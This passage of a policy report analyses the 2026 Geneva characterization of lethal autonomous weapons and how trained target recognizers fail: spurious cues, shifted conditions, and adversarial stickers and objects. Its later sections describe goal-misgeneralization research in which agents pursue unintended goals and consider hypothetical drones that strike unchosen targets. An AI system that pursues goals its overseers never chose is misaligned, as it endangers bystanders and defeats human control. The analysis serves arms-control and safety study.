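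Israel, Greece and South Korea wanted the text to specify lethal force, while Belgium and Denmark warned that this could exclude weapons that should count. As a compromise, paragraph 25(b) keeps a system in the category even when a particular use kills nobody, for example when it only destroys equipment.

### The exception for specific targets

An operator who tells a drone to attack tanks in a valley has set parameters, and paragraph 25 covers the drone. If the operator picks out one tank on a screen and sends the drone to hit it, a person has determined the target and the exception applies, even if the drone flies the last few kilometers alone. Germany connected the exception with "fire-and-forget" systems, such as a missile that finds its own way after a crew aims it at a particular ship. Without an exception of this kind, the three verbs could cover many ordinary homing missiles.

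Groups of targets were harder to deal with. Norway gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. The tanks share a place and a time, so a commander can choose the convoy without singling out each vehicle. Norway did not think the exception should apply to three chosen combatants in different parts of the battlefield, or to targets defined by a trait such as being an enemy vehicle.

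Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August. Under the first wording, people would have to determine every member of the group. Bangladesh worried that the second wording could let a system itself find individual targets within a broader category. The ICRC, Panama and Colombia also favored putting "specific" before "targets". South Korea thought the word would be redundant there, and Spain would accept it only before "group", where the chair had put it.

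The GGE kept the phrase "specific group of targets", but In den Bosch limited it in an understanding he read out on 4 September, which the United Nations transcript records. The people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack must have determined the grouping themselves. He gave the example of a particular formation they had identified. If people supply only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the characterization still covers the system.

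This understanding prevents a state from calling "all tanks in the valley" a specific group. It only partly answers Bangladesh's point, because a drone sent to attack a convoy of 12 trucks may still choose which truck to hit. If an ambulance joined the convoy at the last junction, nobody has considered whether the drone might hit it. The understanding also seems looser than Norway's reading, since three combatants on different hillsides could be a grouping that a commander has determined. A learned target profile makes the exception even harder to apply, as it does the Pentagon's similar "specific target group", because the network cannot tell one convoy's tanks from another's.

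### How long a choice of target stays good

Ireland called the exception a loophole and, crediting Brazil with the argument, warned that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. For example, a crew might identify an ammunition truck parked in an empty field at noon and launch a munition that can circle for hours. By the time the munition finds the truck at two o'clock, the driver might have parked beside a market. The crew would have determined the specific target, but its judgment about nearby civilians would be two hours old.

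The duty of precaution applies to this attack in any case. The December draft also called for limits on the duration and area of a LAWS operation, which would be especially useful here, but those limits don't apply if the exception puts the munition outside the characterization. New Zealand asked states to read the exception narrowly so that such weapons would remain subject to otherwise relevant safeguards.

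Brazil wanted the exception to also depend on the moment and circumstances of the attack. A version that In den Bosch put on the screen required people to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. Israel objected that the essential question was who had determined the target. Japan doubted that anyone could determine the moment precisely, and preferred American wording that referred to the timing of the attack. Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement", which Norway, Canada and others supported.

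China argued that passively activated weapons, apparently meaning mines and similar devices, have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. In China's view, requiring operators to determine that moment would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. This objection is weak for mines, because someone who lays a minefield has rarely determined a specific target and so could not use the exception anyway. It is stronger for a weapon that waits for one particular ship to pass.

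Singapore noticed a problem with the British wording. Nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, because the weather changes and the enemy moves, so a crew can only take into account the circumstances it anticipates. Singapore proposed saying that instead, and South Korea agreed. Singapore was right about the verb "determine", but its proposal would have added little protection, because a crew could consider the expected conditions carefully and still launch a munition on a ten-hour flight. A limit on the age of the human assessment would address Ireland's worry more directly, but it would be hard to write, because an assessment could stay valid for hours for a warship in open sea but only for minutes for a truck in a town.

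In den Bosch did not mention timing or circumstances when he recorded his understandings. It is unclear how much of Brazil's proposal remains in the adopted sentence.

### Capability, whatever the purpose

The chair was emphatic that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them in the paragraph, including the manner of engagement. The designers' purpose and the system's primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them.

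Much of the debate had been over whether the definition should cover components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target, or components that "can" do so. Israel wanted "to" because, in its view, this linked the components more clearly to those functions. Britain wanted "can", and Germany, Norway, Canada, Belgium and Japan were among those who agreed. The choice would affect, for example, a naval gun that normally waits for a sailor's approval but also has an automatic mode. Under "to", the owner could say that the gun is not meant for automatic fire, while under "can" the gun would count because it has that mode. Ireland had warned that wording based on what a system was designed to do would create another loophole.

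The US directive gives more weight to intention when it defines semi-autonomous weapons. Under the chair's understanding of paragraph 25, the department's intention would make no difference if the weapon could also select targets by itself. The United States joined the consensus on the report without having to change its directive, so the two tests can classify the same drone differently.

The capability rule and the exception are in some tension, because capability is a property of the weapon, while the exception depends on what people decided before a particular attack. The same drone can fall outside the characterization when its crew chooses one tank, and inside it when the crew sends it to search a valley. Officials who buy or review the drone cannot know how every future crew will use it, so they would be wise to treat it as a LAWS.

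### Finding out what a trained weapon can do

Engineers can usually tell whether a programmed weapon can attack without an operator's command by reading its software. If the software contains no instruction to do so, the weapon cannot, barring a fault. Much of this method also works for trained weapons. In the classifier drone, a person wrote the attack rule, and a reader can see that no human approval comes between the classifier's score and the drone's dive. Inspectors would need tests to learn which objects the drone would attack, but they could establish that it selects targets by itself from the software alone.

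The capability rule is harder to apply when target selection arises in the learned part of a system. Suppose developers train a drone's tracker to follow a truck that a pilot has chosen. Smoke hides the truck for three seconds, and then the tracker locks on to a similar truck nearby and the drone completes its dive. If tests show that this happens regularly, the drone can in effect select a target, although its developers only wanted it to follow one. A capability test lets inspectors count this behavior, which a purpose test would not cover. Yet the exception might still exclude the attack because the pilot did determine a specific target, in which case the capability rule would not protect the people in the second truck.

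One flight can show that a weapon has a capability, but a hundred uneventful flights do not rule one out, because testers may not have tried the conditions that would reveal it, such as smoke. Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* that real-world testing is essential for uncovering latent failure modes, and that relying only on simulation for weapons AI could lead to catastrophic oversights. The argument concerns failures, but it applies equally to capabilities that nobody asked for, since both can stay hidden until a weapon meets unfamiliar conditions. A government may honestly say that its drone cannot select targets, but it knows only how the drone behaved in the conditions it tested.

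States would also have to decide how well a weapon must perform before it counts as capable. It makes more sense to count any system that picks out an object as a target and attacks it, whether or not it identifies the object correctly, than to require a minimum accuracy. Such a requirement would perversely exempt the least accurate weapons, such as one whose network confuses tractors with tanks four times in ten.

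A software update could turn a drone that only follows vehicles a pilot has chosen into one that searches for them, without changing its hardware or serial number. Ukrainian developers already retrain recognition models on new battlefield data. If "capable" included anything an update could add, almost every drone with a camera and a suitable processor would be a LAWS. In den Bosch spoke of systems that have the capability when someone uses them, which supports judging the version installed at the time. This reading is more workable, but an inspector could then vouch only for the version examined, not for later ones.

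### The four example weapons

The table applies the chair's understandings to the example weapons. For each weapon, it shows one mission in which the crew gives the weapon a type of target and an area to search, and another in which the crew has determined a single target.

| Example | Searching for a type of target | Attacking one target the crew determined | How to establish what it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
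| Radar-homing munition | Covered | Outside the characterization | Read the program and the signal library |
| Classifier drone | Covered | Outside the characterization | Read the attack rule and test the network |
| Maneuver drone | Covered | Outside the characterization | Read the target library and test how the drone attacks |
| Field-learning drone | Covered | Outside the characterization | As for the classifier drone, but results can go out of date during a flight |

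All four weapons get the same answers, which is good evidence that the Geneva text does not presuppose programmed targeting. Nigeria praised the paragraph during the debate as technologically neutral, and on this point it was right. Because the answers are the same, the characterization alone gives states no reason to examine the classifier drone more closely than the munition. Any extra scrutiny has to come from other provisions, but Russia, the United States and others had the references to predictability and reliability removed from the report, according to Human Rights Watch.

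The maneuver drone shows why Brazil's proposal mattered. When the drone's crew sends it to attack one particular radar, people have determined the target, and the exception applies. But the drone has learned to wait behind a ridge and strike during a change of shift, so training has in effect determined the moment of the attack. The version that in den Bosch put on the screen, which included the words "the moment of engagement", would have kept this attack inside the characterization. Under Singapore's version, the attack could fall outside it, provided the crew had considered the circumstances they anticipated.

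The drone that learns in the field remains covered as its weights change, because the rule on parameters does not require the target profile to stay fixed. A separate clause on mission parameters deals with changes that a system makes during use. The capability rule is harder to apply to a similar drone that can only follow a chosen vehicle when it takes off, but learns to find new ones during the flight. That drone would begin to meet the characterization in mid-flight, and its operator might not know.

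### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report recommended that the treaty's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wanted a mandate to negotiate one. In October, a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

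The conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November but ran into the early hours of 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Jurist reports that Russia opposed a treaty mandate, arguing that existing international humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and that the United States favored voluntary norms. Løvold, who is critical of the outcome, says the text weakened during the final night. At around two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past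 three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The GGE's mandate for 2027 and 2028 is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will settle the instrument's legal status afterwards. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

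The new talks can reopen paragraph 25, since states adopted it without prejudice to later understandings. But it would be hard to change because decisions require consensus. Russia or the United States could block a broader characterization, and any state that wants a treaty could block a narrower one.

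## Who chooses the target when its description is learned from data?

People choose the kind of target, and usually the area and time of the search, but a trained weapon picks out the individual object using a pattern learned from data rather than written by a person. If the operator specifies "tank", the learned pattern for that word may match some things that are not tanks and miss some that are. The danger from this mismatch depends heavily on how many civilian vehicles the weapon encounters.

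### From photographs to a match

Suppose a team is building the recognizer for the classifier drone. It collects images, perhaps from flights over battlefields and training grounds. Annotators then draw a box around each vehicle and label it. They have to settle questions that the word "tank" leaves open, such as whether a burnt-out hulk or a recovery vehicle built on a tank's chassis counts. Training adjusts the weights until the network's scores mostly agree with the annotators' labels.

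The team checks the result on a test set of labeled images kept out of training. iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), by an expert panel funded by the German government, explains that performance on real-world data depends on how well the training and test images represent the place of use. Someone then sets a score threshold, and in flight the software declares a match for any vehicle that scores above it. A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that the vehicle is a tank only if someone has checked that, in similar images, about 93% of vehicles with that score are tanks.

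People have made many choices by this point, but nobody has picked the individual vehicle. Article 36 (2024), a British organization that campaigns for limits on such weapons, treats this as the key feature of the whole category. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari for the Lieber Institute, divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether this kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object in front of the weapon is one. Before launch, people can decide that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but they cannot know whether a shape the sensor finds an hour later will be a launcher or a civilian van.

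That is equally true of the radar-homing munition, which also finds its own radar. Training changes the link between the word and the object. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares Israel's Harpy with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb whose maker, Rafael, says that it learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike. Harpy detects a hostile radar's emissions, the feature that defines the category. The SPICE-250 relies on learned visual features in place of the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely those features match the legal category. This description of the bomb rests on the manufacturer's publicity, but the contrast applies to any camera-based recognizer. A military lawyer who approves "tanks" as a category has not approved some other feature, such as mud, that the network may have learned to detect instead.

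### Cues that happen to accompany the target

A network may learn to identify an object by parts of a picture that its developers consider irrelevant. The ICRC noted in 2019 that if every training picture of a cat shows it on a chair, the network may recognize cats only on chairs, or label an empty chair as a cat.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, produced this fault on purpose. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labeled a picture "wolf" when there was snow or a light patch at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture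 had produced the prediction, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

The experiment was very small, and the researchers deliberately set it up to produce the fault, so it shows how the fault can arise but not how often it does. A large, varied training set makes any single accidental cue less useful to the network, but militaries can't always get varied pictures of enemy equipment. If most of a team's tank images come from one muddy spring offensive and most of its tractor images from summer, the network can tell most of them apart by detecting mud. A test set taken from the same footage would have the same flaw, so the drone would pass the test despite relying on mud.

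The students' second answers are more encouraging because they suggest that people can recognize a bad cue once someone points it out. This works best when the cue is as obvious as snow, but a network may instead use a texture or a combination of edges that people have no name for.

### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate disguise

A pattern can work well on the images it was learned from and fail on others. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described such a case in 2021, according to Defense One. An experimental targeting program had learned from images of a single missile, taken by a sensor at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from another sensor, which looked almost straight down, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, though its confidence scores suggested about 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong." Raising the confidence threshold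 offers little protection in such a case, because the wrong answers also get high scores.

Weather can have a similar effect. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that the algorithms in Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis program, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, but only about 30% of the time in snow. Recognition models have improved a great deal since then, so both figures are probably out of date. The drop in snow is still instructive because it happened in a well-funded program that had been running for years.

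More recent work on weapons, such as that of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, describes this problem but does not measure it. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that an army can change its uniforms, so a frozen pattern can go out of date even when the place and the weather stay the same.

An enemy can also cause a mismatch deliberately. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent days training a system to detect approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people looked like, so it missed a moving box that a human sentry would have noticed.

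More technical disguises are calculated from the network's weights. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, calculated where to put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a speed limit sign. The classifier made this mistake in all of their laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a calculated surface pattern. A standard classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles.

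The turtle is the more worrying result for civilians. Soldiers have always hidden tanks, and when they succeed the attacker misses a target. But if a network mistakes a harmless object for a weapon, a bystander could die, and an enemy might even arrange this to discredit the attacker. Such tricks are harder in the field than in a laboratory. The ICRC points out that the altered pattern has to survive rotation and zooming, and that an image that fools one network may not fool another. But an enemy who captures a drone can study its network, and a frozen network stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it.

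iPRAW describes the resulting dilemma. Commanders need a weapon whose behavior they can anticipate, and an enemy who can anticipate it too can deceive it. Harpy has the same weakness in a simpler form, since a decoy transmitter can attract it. But its owners know that it responds to radar signals, and so know what sort of decoy to expect.

### Goals that only coincided in training

A weapon trained by reinforcement learning can recognize everything correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. The robot that learned to walk on its elbows had a badly chosen reward. Goal misgeneralization is a separate problem in which the reward is right, but the training situations never distinguish the intended goal from another that earns the same reward.

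In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent, a program that learns to act, to run and jump through video game levels to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skillfully as before. It had learned to reach the end, which until then had always meant getting the coin. Placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels made the mistake less common.

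Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, used a game closer to combat. The agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one attacking monster and was then used up. The training games lasted 25 steps, so monsters were usually still around at the end and shields were nearly always worth collecting. In later games of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at a fairly high rate even after the monsters were gone and the shields were useless. The scoring was correct, but the training games had been too short for the agent to learn when shields stopped being useful.

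These results come from simple games. Colijn and Podar describe weapons with the same problem, such as a surveillance drone that starts tracking aid convoys, but their scenarios are invented. The same thing could plausibly happen to the maneuver drone. Suppose every radar in its simulator had a generator truck parked next to it. Diving at the truck also destroyed the radar, so both choices earned full points, and training might have settled on the truck because it is easier to hit. Suppose also that a crew in the field connects the generator to the radar with a long cable and parks it beside a school. The drone correctly matches the radar to an entry in its printed library, then dives at the truck. The operator chose "radar", the library contains only radars, and neither the operator nor the engineers ever chose the truck as a target.

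The coin experiment suggests that developers could prevent this particular failure by moving the generator around in the simulator, but they would first have to think of doing so. Very many things happen to go together in a simulator, and developers have no reason to look for them when the drone hits every radar in testing.

### The same recognizer among many civilians and among few

Even a good recognizer makes mistakes, and how many of its matches are mistaken depends on what else is in view. Take one that finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. If an area contains M military and C civilian vehicles, then on average:

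share of matches that are wrong = 0.02 × C ÷ (0.02 × C + 0.95 × M)

The recognizer has the same network, threshold and error rates in two places. In the place with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, it correctly flags an average of 19 military vehicles and wrongly flags 19.6 civilian ones, so about half of its matches are wrong. In the place with 20 of each, it wrongly flags an average of 0.4 civilian vehicles, and about 2% of its matches are wrong.

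| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 19 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 20 | 100 | 19 | 2 | 10% |
| 20 | 980 | 19 | 19.6 | 51% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 19 | 100 | 84% |

To work out how likely a match is to be right, an operator needs an estimate of civilian traffic as well as the developer's advertised rates, such as "95% detection, 2% false alarms." Civilian traffic changes between noon and midnight and when people start to flee.

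The difference can decide whether an attack is lawful. Sari reports that Norway's military manual permits an attack only if it is "more likely than not" that the person or object is a lawful target, while the French and Spanish manuals require reasonable certainty. If the operator has no other information, a match among 980 civilian vehicles has a 49% chance of being right and just fails the Norwegian test, while a match among 20 has a 98% chance and passes. Sari thinks the search for a fixed level of certainty is misguided because the level should depend on the military advantage and the risk of a mistake, but someone would still have to know roughly how likely a mistake is.

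Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the recognizer miss more military vehicles. Suppose a higher threshold reduced detection from 95% to 80% and false alarms from 2% to 0.2%. Among 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, the recognizer would then make 16 correct matches and about two wrong ones, so about 11% of its matches would be wrong. It would also miss four military vehicles instead of one. Setting the threshold is one of the most consequential choices people make about a trained weapon, but a commander who has been given only the word "tank" may not know that someone chose a threshold.

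Autonomous weapons have mostly operated away from civilians, but the ICRC warns that militaries have recently begun to loosen that constraint. A recognizer with a good record at sea could do far worse near a town, even if it recognized every type of vehicle as well as before.

The arithmetic also assumes that a clear line separates the two groups, which is roughly true for vehicles but often not for people. Stop Killer Robots (2025) argues that there is "no stable and universal 'combatant' target profile", because whether someone is a lawful target depends on context. The campaign wants strict rules on weapons that target people, but this point is sound whether or not one shares its aims. A farmer with a rifle can look identical to a fighter with one, and more training pictures will not help a system tell them apart if the difference isn't visible.

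### Human spotters and simple sensors also make mistakes

Defenders of these weapons can reply that a human spotter with the same error rates would also be wrong about half the time among 980 civilian vehicles. People have made terrible mistakes with far more time than a drone has. In August 2021, American analysts followed a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours before a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

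Written rules have failed as well. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and a British inquiry found that the criteria for that class were too broad.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction (2025)* argues that the relevant legal question is when commanders must take greater care, whatever technology they use. It holds that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters can limit where and when militaries use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

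This is a convincing argument against requiring trained weapons to be perfect. If a recognizer made fewer mistakes than soldiers looking at the same scenes, refusing to use it could lead to more civilian deaths. But someone has to make that comparison, and the available figures do not settle it. Manson reported that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. The analysts' advantage in 2024 may since have shrunk or reversed. The figures also don't show how many tractors the analysts or the software mistook for tanks.

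Image recognition can also make errors no human would, such as labeling a cat as a football, according to the ICRC. The ICRC acknowledges, though, that researchers have made altered images that fool people. More importantly, every copy of a network has the same weights, so if one drone mistakes a certain model of farm truck for a rocket launcher, a thousand drones with that software will do the same in the same conditions. Two tired soldiers are less likely to share exactly the same blind spot, and one can question the other's judgment.

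In the Patriot case, the inquiry could point to the criteria, and engineers could narrow them. After a wrong strike by the classifier drone, investigators would have the picture and the score of 0.93. They could vary the picture to see what lowers the score, and developers could retrain the network, but there would be no single criterion to correct. Human judgment can't be inspected directly either, but armies manage it by asking soldiers for their reasons and relying on long experience of how people make mistakes.

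### Does the exception for a chosen group still hold?

The Geneva exception covers targets people have determined themselves. A crew may choose a group by place and time, while the recognizer in its weapon identifies targets by appearance. Whether the exception makes sense for a trained weapon depends on what connects the crew's choice to the object the weapon hits.

The connection between a pilot's choice and the object the drone hits is strong if the pilot marks a tank and the drone tracks it continuously until impact, because training has only helped the drone follow an object that a person selected.

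Now suppose that a crew sees a convoy of 12 tanks and sends a munition to the area where it expects to find them. On arrival, the munition looks for anything that scores as a tank. Fifty civilian vehicles are also in the area, and the recognizer has the error rates given above. On average it makes 11.4 correct matches and one wrong one, so about 8% of its matches are wrong. If the convoy has already left, no match can be correct. The munition would still find at least one "tank" among the 50 civilian vehicles about 64% of the time, assuming that it scores each vehicle once and that its mistakes are independent:

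1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The crew determined a specific group, but the weapon cannot detect whether that group is still there. The chair's understanding of 4 September, in the United Nations transcript, supports two answers. The exception could apply because the crew determined the grouping itself, or the weapon could stay in the category because the munition picks objects from a class on arrival. The second answer is better, because under the first the crew's intention would take the weapon out of the category even though the attack itself depends on a class, "things that score above 0.9 as a tank".

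Sari wants to keep the exception, but his reasoning supports the same limit. He draws the line at the determination of the specific target because people can verify an object only after someone has selected it. If the munition meets a vehicle that nobody in the crew has seen, the crew has not verified that vehicle. The exception should therefore apply only if something besides the learned pattern ties the weapon to the chosen group. This could be an unbroken track, or an area so small and a flight so short that nothing else there could match the pattern.

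Whether a person or a learned pattern determines the target can depend on a weapon's settings. As Rafael describes the SPICE-250, the pilot chooses a target type and assigns each bomb a particular target. If a bomb can't find its assigned target, the user's policy determines whether it may attack another object. If the policy allows this, the learned pattern may determine the replacement; otherwise, a person has determined the target. Rafael described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible future addition, so it is unclear whether any bomb in service does this.

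The crew's own choice may also depend on a trained recognizer. A reconnaissance drone might outline 12 vehicles on a screen and label them "tank formation", and an officer might accept the outline and launch. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the component that identifies a candidate target in a network of sensors and weapons may change with the circumstances. The officer might not know which model drew the outline, or whether its training pictures resembled the terrain on the screen. A person can reasonably be said to have determined the group if the officer studied the images and would have rejected a row of farm trucks. If the officer only pressed "accept", the model largely determined it, and a second network that looks for "tanks" on arrival may make the same mistake, especially if both learned from the same pictures.

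Whether or not the exception applies, the general law prohibits weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports a dispute over how specific the objective must be when a weapon relies on preprogrammed target profiles. Some argue that a class of targets is enough, but even then the attacker has to direct the weapon at that class. An operator who sends out a drone to attack "tanks" has directed it at tanks only to the extent that the learned pattern distinguishes them from the other vehicles present at that place and time.

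## What did negotiators mean by a weapon that learns or adapts?

Negotiators have meant two different things. In 2018, China defined LAWS partly by an ability to learn beyond what people expect, and France took a similar position, so no weapon that anyone was known to own counted as LAWS. The Geneva drafts of 2025 and 2026 instead treat learning as one way an autonomous weapon might change the limits people set for its mission. This approach can apply to real weapons, but it mainly covers changes after launch, when the weights of most trained weapons are already fixed.

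### Learning as a defining feature

In April 2018, China gave the GGE a position paper that listed five basic characteristics of LAWS. The weapon had to carry a lethal payload, operate without human control for the whole task, be impossible to stop once started, and have indiscriminate effects. The fifth characteristic was "evolution", which, in the wording quoted by the website Lawfare, means that the device learns by interacting with its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations".

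Lawfare pointed out that this definition leaves out a lot. A highly autonomous weapon would not count if people had even limited involvement and the weapon could distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. A weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction would not count either.

None of the four example weapons meets the Chinese definition. The radar-homing munition never learns, and the classifier drone stopped learning before deployment. The field-learning drone comes closest, since it may start to attack trucks nobody expected it to attack. But it still picks out some vehicles and ignores others, so its effects are not indiscriminate in China's sense of killing regardless of the target. Even if it learned to attack everything, an off switch would keep it outside the definition.

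"Evolution" is hard to apply even on its own. The maneuver drone learned in a simulator to strike during a change of shift, a tactic nobody had planned. The drone evolved before deployment if the simulator counts as its environment, but it never evolves if only the battlefield counts. It is also unclear whose expectations matter. A developer who installs online learning expects the weapon to change, without knowing exactly how.

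Other delegations also suggested demanding criteria. A United Nations summary of the April 2018 session includes, among the attributes they proposed, that the system would be outside the chain of command and free of human control once activated. The summary also records their view that purely technical criteria could only be a reference point, because the technology was changing so fast.

In a July working paper, China (2022) kept the five features almost word for word but used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon therefore no longer had to evolve to be called autonomous. China suggested that states could follow the example of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which banned those lasers in 1995 before they came into wide use. The proposed ban would still have covered no weapon in service, since it applied only to systems with all five features. It would also have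 added little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

*China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes researchers who interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE. Unlike critics of China's definition, the delegates did not consider it narrow, because they thought that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. That is a fair defense of the human control criterion, but it does not justify requiring all five features together, since few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that killed regardless of its target.

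France reached a similar result. Its 2016 paper for the treaty talks described LAWS as future systems that would have no link to the chain of command and would probably have to teach themselves, because nobody could program them for every situation. In April 2021, the French defense ministry's ethics committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own operating rules, including those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use, and could act without any human commander assessing the situation. The committee advised France to renounce such weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones under certain conditions.

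The French test excludes Harpy, whose rules are fixed, and any drone with a frozen classifier. Its implications for the field-learning drone are less clear. The drone's written rule, "attack above 0.9", stays the same throughout the flight, but as its weights change, so do the vehicles that score above 0.9. Someone who thinks of a weapon's rules as lines of code would conclude that the drone had not changed its rules. This is one of the few places where an official definition seems to be based on a programmed machine, even though its drafters were trying to describe a learning one.

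France later moved away from self-modification as the dividing line. In joint papers with Germany and other European states in 2021 and 2022, it proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the others. The working characterization of LAWS in paragraph 25 of the 2026 report does not require a weapon to learn or rewrite its rules, and both China and France joined the consensus on it.

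### A limit on what the weapon may change

By December 2025, learning had moved from the definition to the measures for keeping weapons under control. In that month's rolling text, the GGE on LAWS listed measures that states "should" take. One was to ensure that the system could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Real-time machine learning appears to mean online learning.

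The text does not define mission parameters, but they probably include the limits listed in the measure just before this one, which cover the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. If a crew sends a drone to attack tanks in a particular valley before noon, the drone should not decide by itself to attack trucks, cross into the next valley or keep hunting after noon.

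The word "including" makes machine learning only one example, so the December clause also covers programmed weapons. For example, an engineer could write a rule that widens the search area by ten kilometers whenever a munition finds no radar within half an hour. The munition would then change a mission parameter without learning anything. Whether it does so without human intervention depends on whether someone who knew about the rule approved the wider area.

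The clause changed repeatedly in the last week of talks. Its number also changed, from 38(c) in the chair's suggestions of 1 September to 37(d) in the draft of 3 September and 36(d) by the following evening. On 1 September, delegations were discussing a version that required a human to have "executed or authorized" any substantial modification, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. Denmark welcomed the removal of the words "while active in an operational context", which had limited the clause to when the weapon was in use.

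It is unclear whether the words about machine learning survived in the adopted report. The debate suggests that the chair had already dropped them. Israel, China, Belgium, Denmark and the United Arab Emirates all discussed the clause in some detail on 1 September, and none of them mentioned learning. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the same day, did not mention it either and described the clause as an assurance that only a human could change "the system's target and mission parameters". These omissions are weak evidence, however, especially in an unofficial transcript.

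If the words were removed, the general rule about modifications would still cover those that come from learning, but a government could more easily argue that it did not apply. It could say that its drone's mission parameters were still "tanks, this valley, until noon", and that a change in the network's weights had not modified any of them. The December wording makes that argument difficult because it includes learning as a way mission parameters can change.

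### Who has to approve a change, and how large must it be?

Israel wanted to replace the requirement for human authorization with a ban on modifications "in a way that would violate IHL". It argued that lawful updates might occur within predefined legal and technical constraints without a person's involvement at the time. That concern is reasonable for small adjustments, but the revised clause would have added almost nothing, because IHL already prohibits unlawful attacks. It would also have allowed a drone sent to destroy a radar to start attacking barracks, which are normally lawful targets, even though nobody had chosen to attack them.

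China worried that the clause could imply human control throughout an operation and rule out reliable authorization in advance. It had earlier treated unexpected learning as a characteristic of the worst weapons, but here it resisted a rule that would restrict such learning. The two positions are compatible if China was concerned only about authorization before launch. The United States called the clause problematic in practice and in law but did not give its reasons in that intervention. The United Arab Emirates supported the wording because it preserved human control over substantial changes.

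Belgium had the opposite worry, that the clause would let any human approve a change. A drone could send a proposed modification to an employee of its manufacturer, who might accept it without knowing anything about the battle. Belgium asked for the words "a human operating the system". The chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised the clause two days later. He described his changes as mainly stylistic, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 3 September, so he probably did not adopt Belgium's wording. Belgium's point matters for trained weapons because the engineers who understand an update will often not be the commanders who know where the civilians are.

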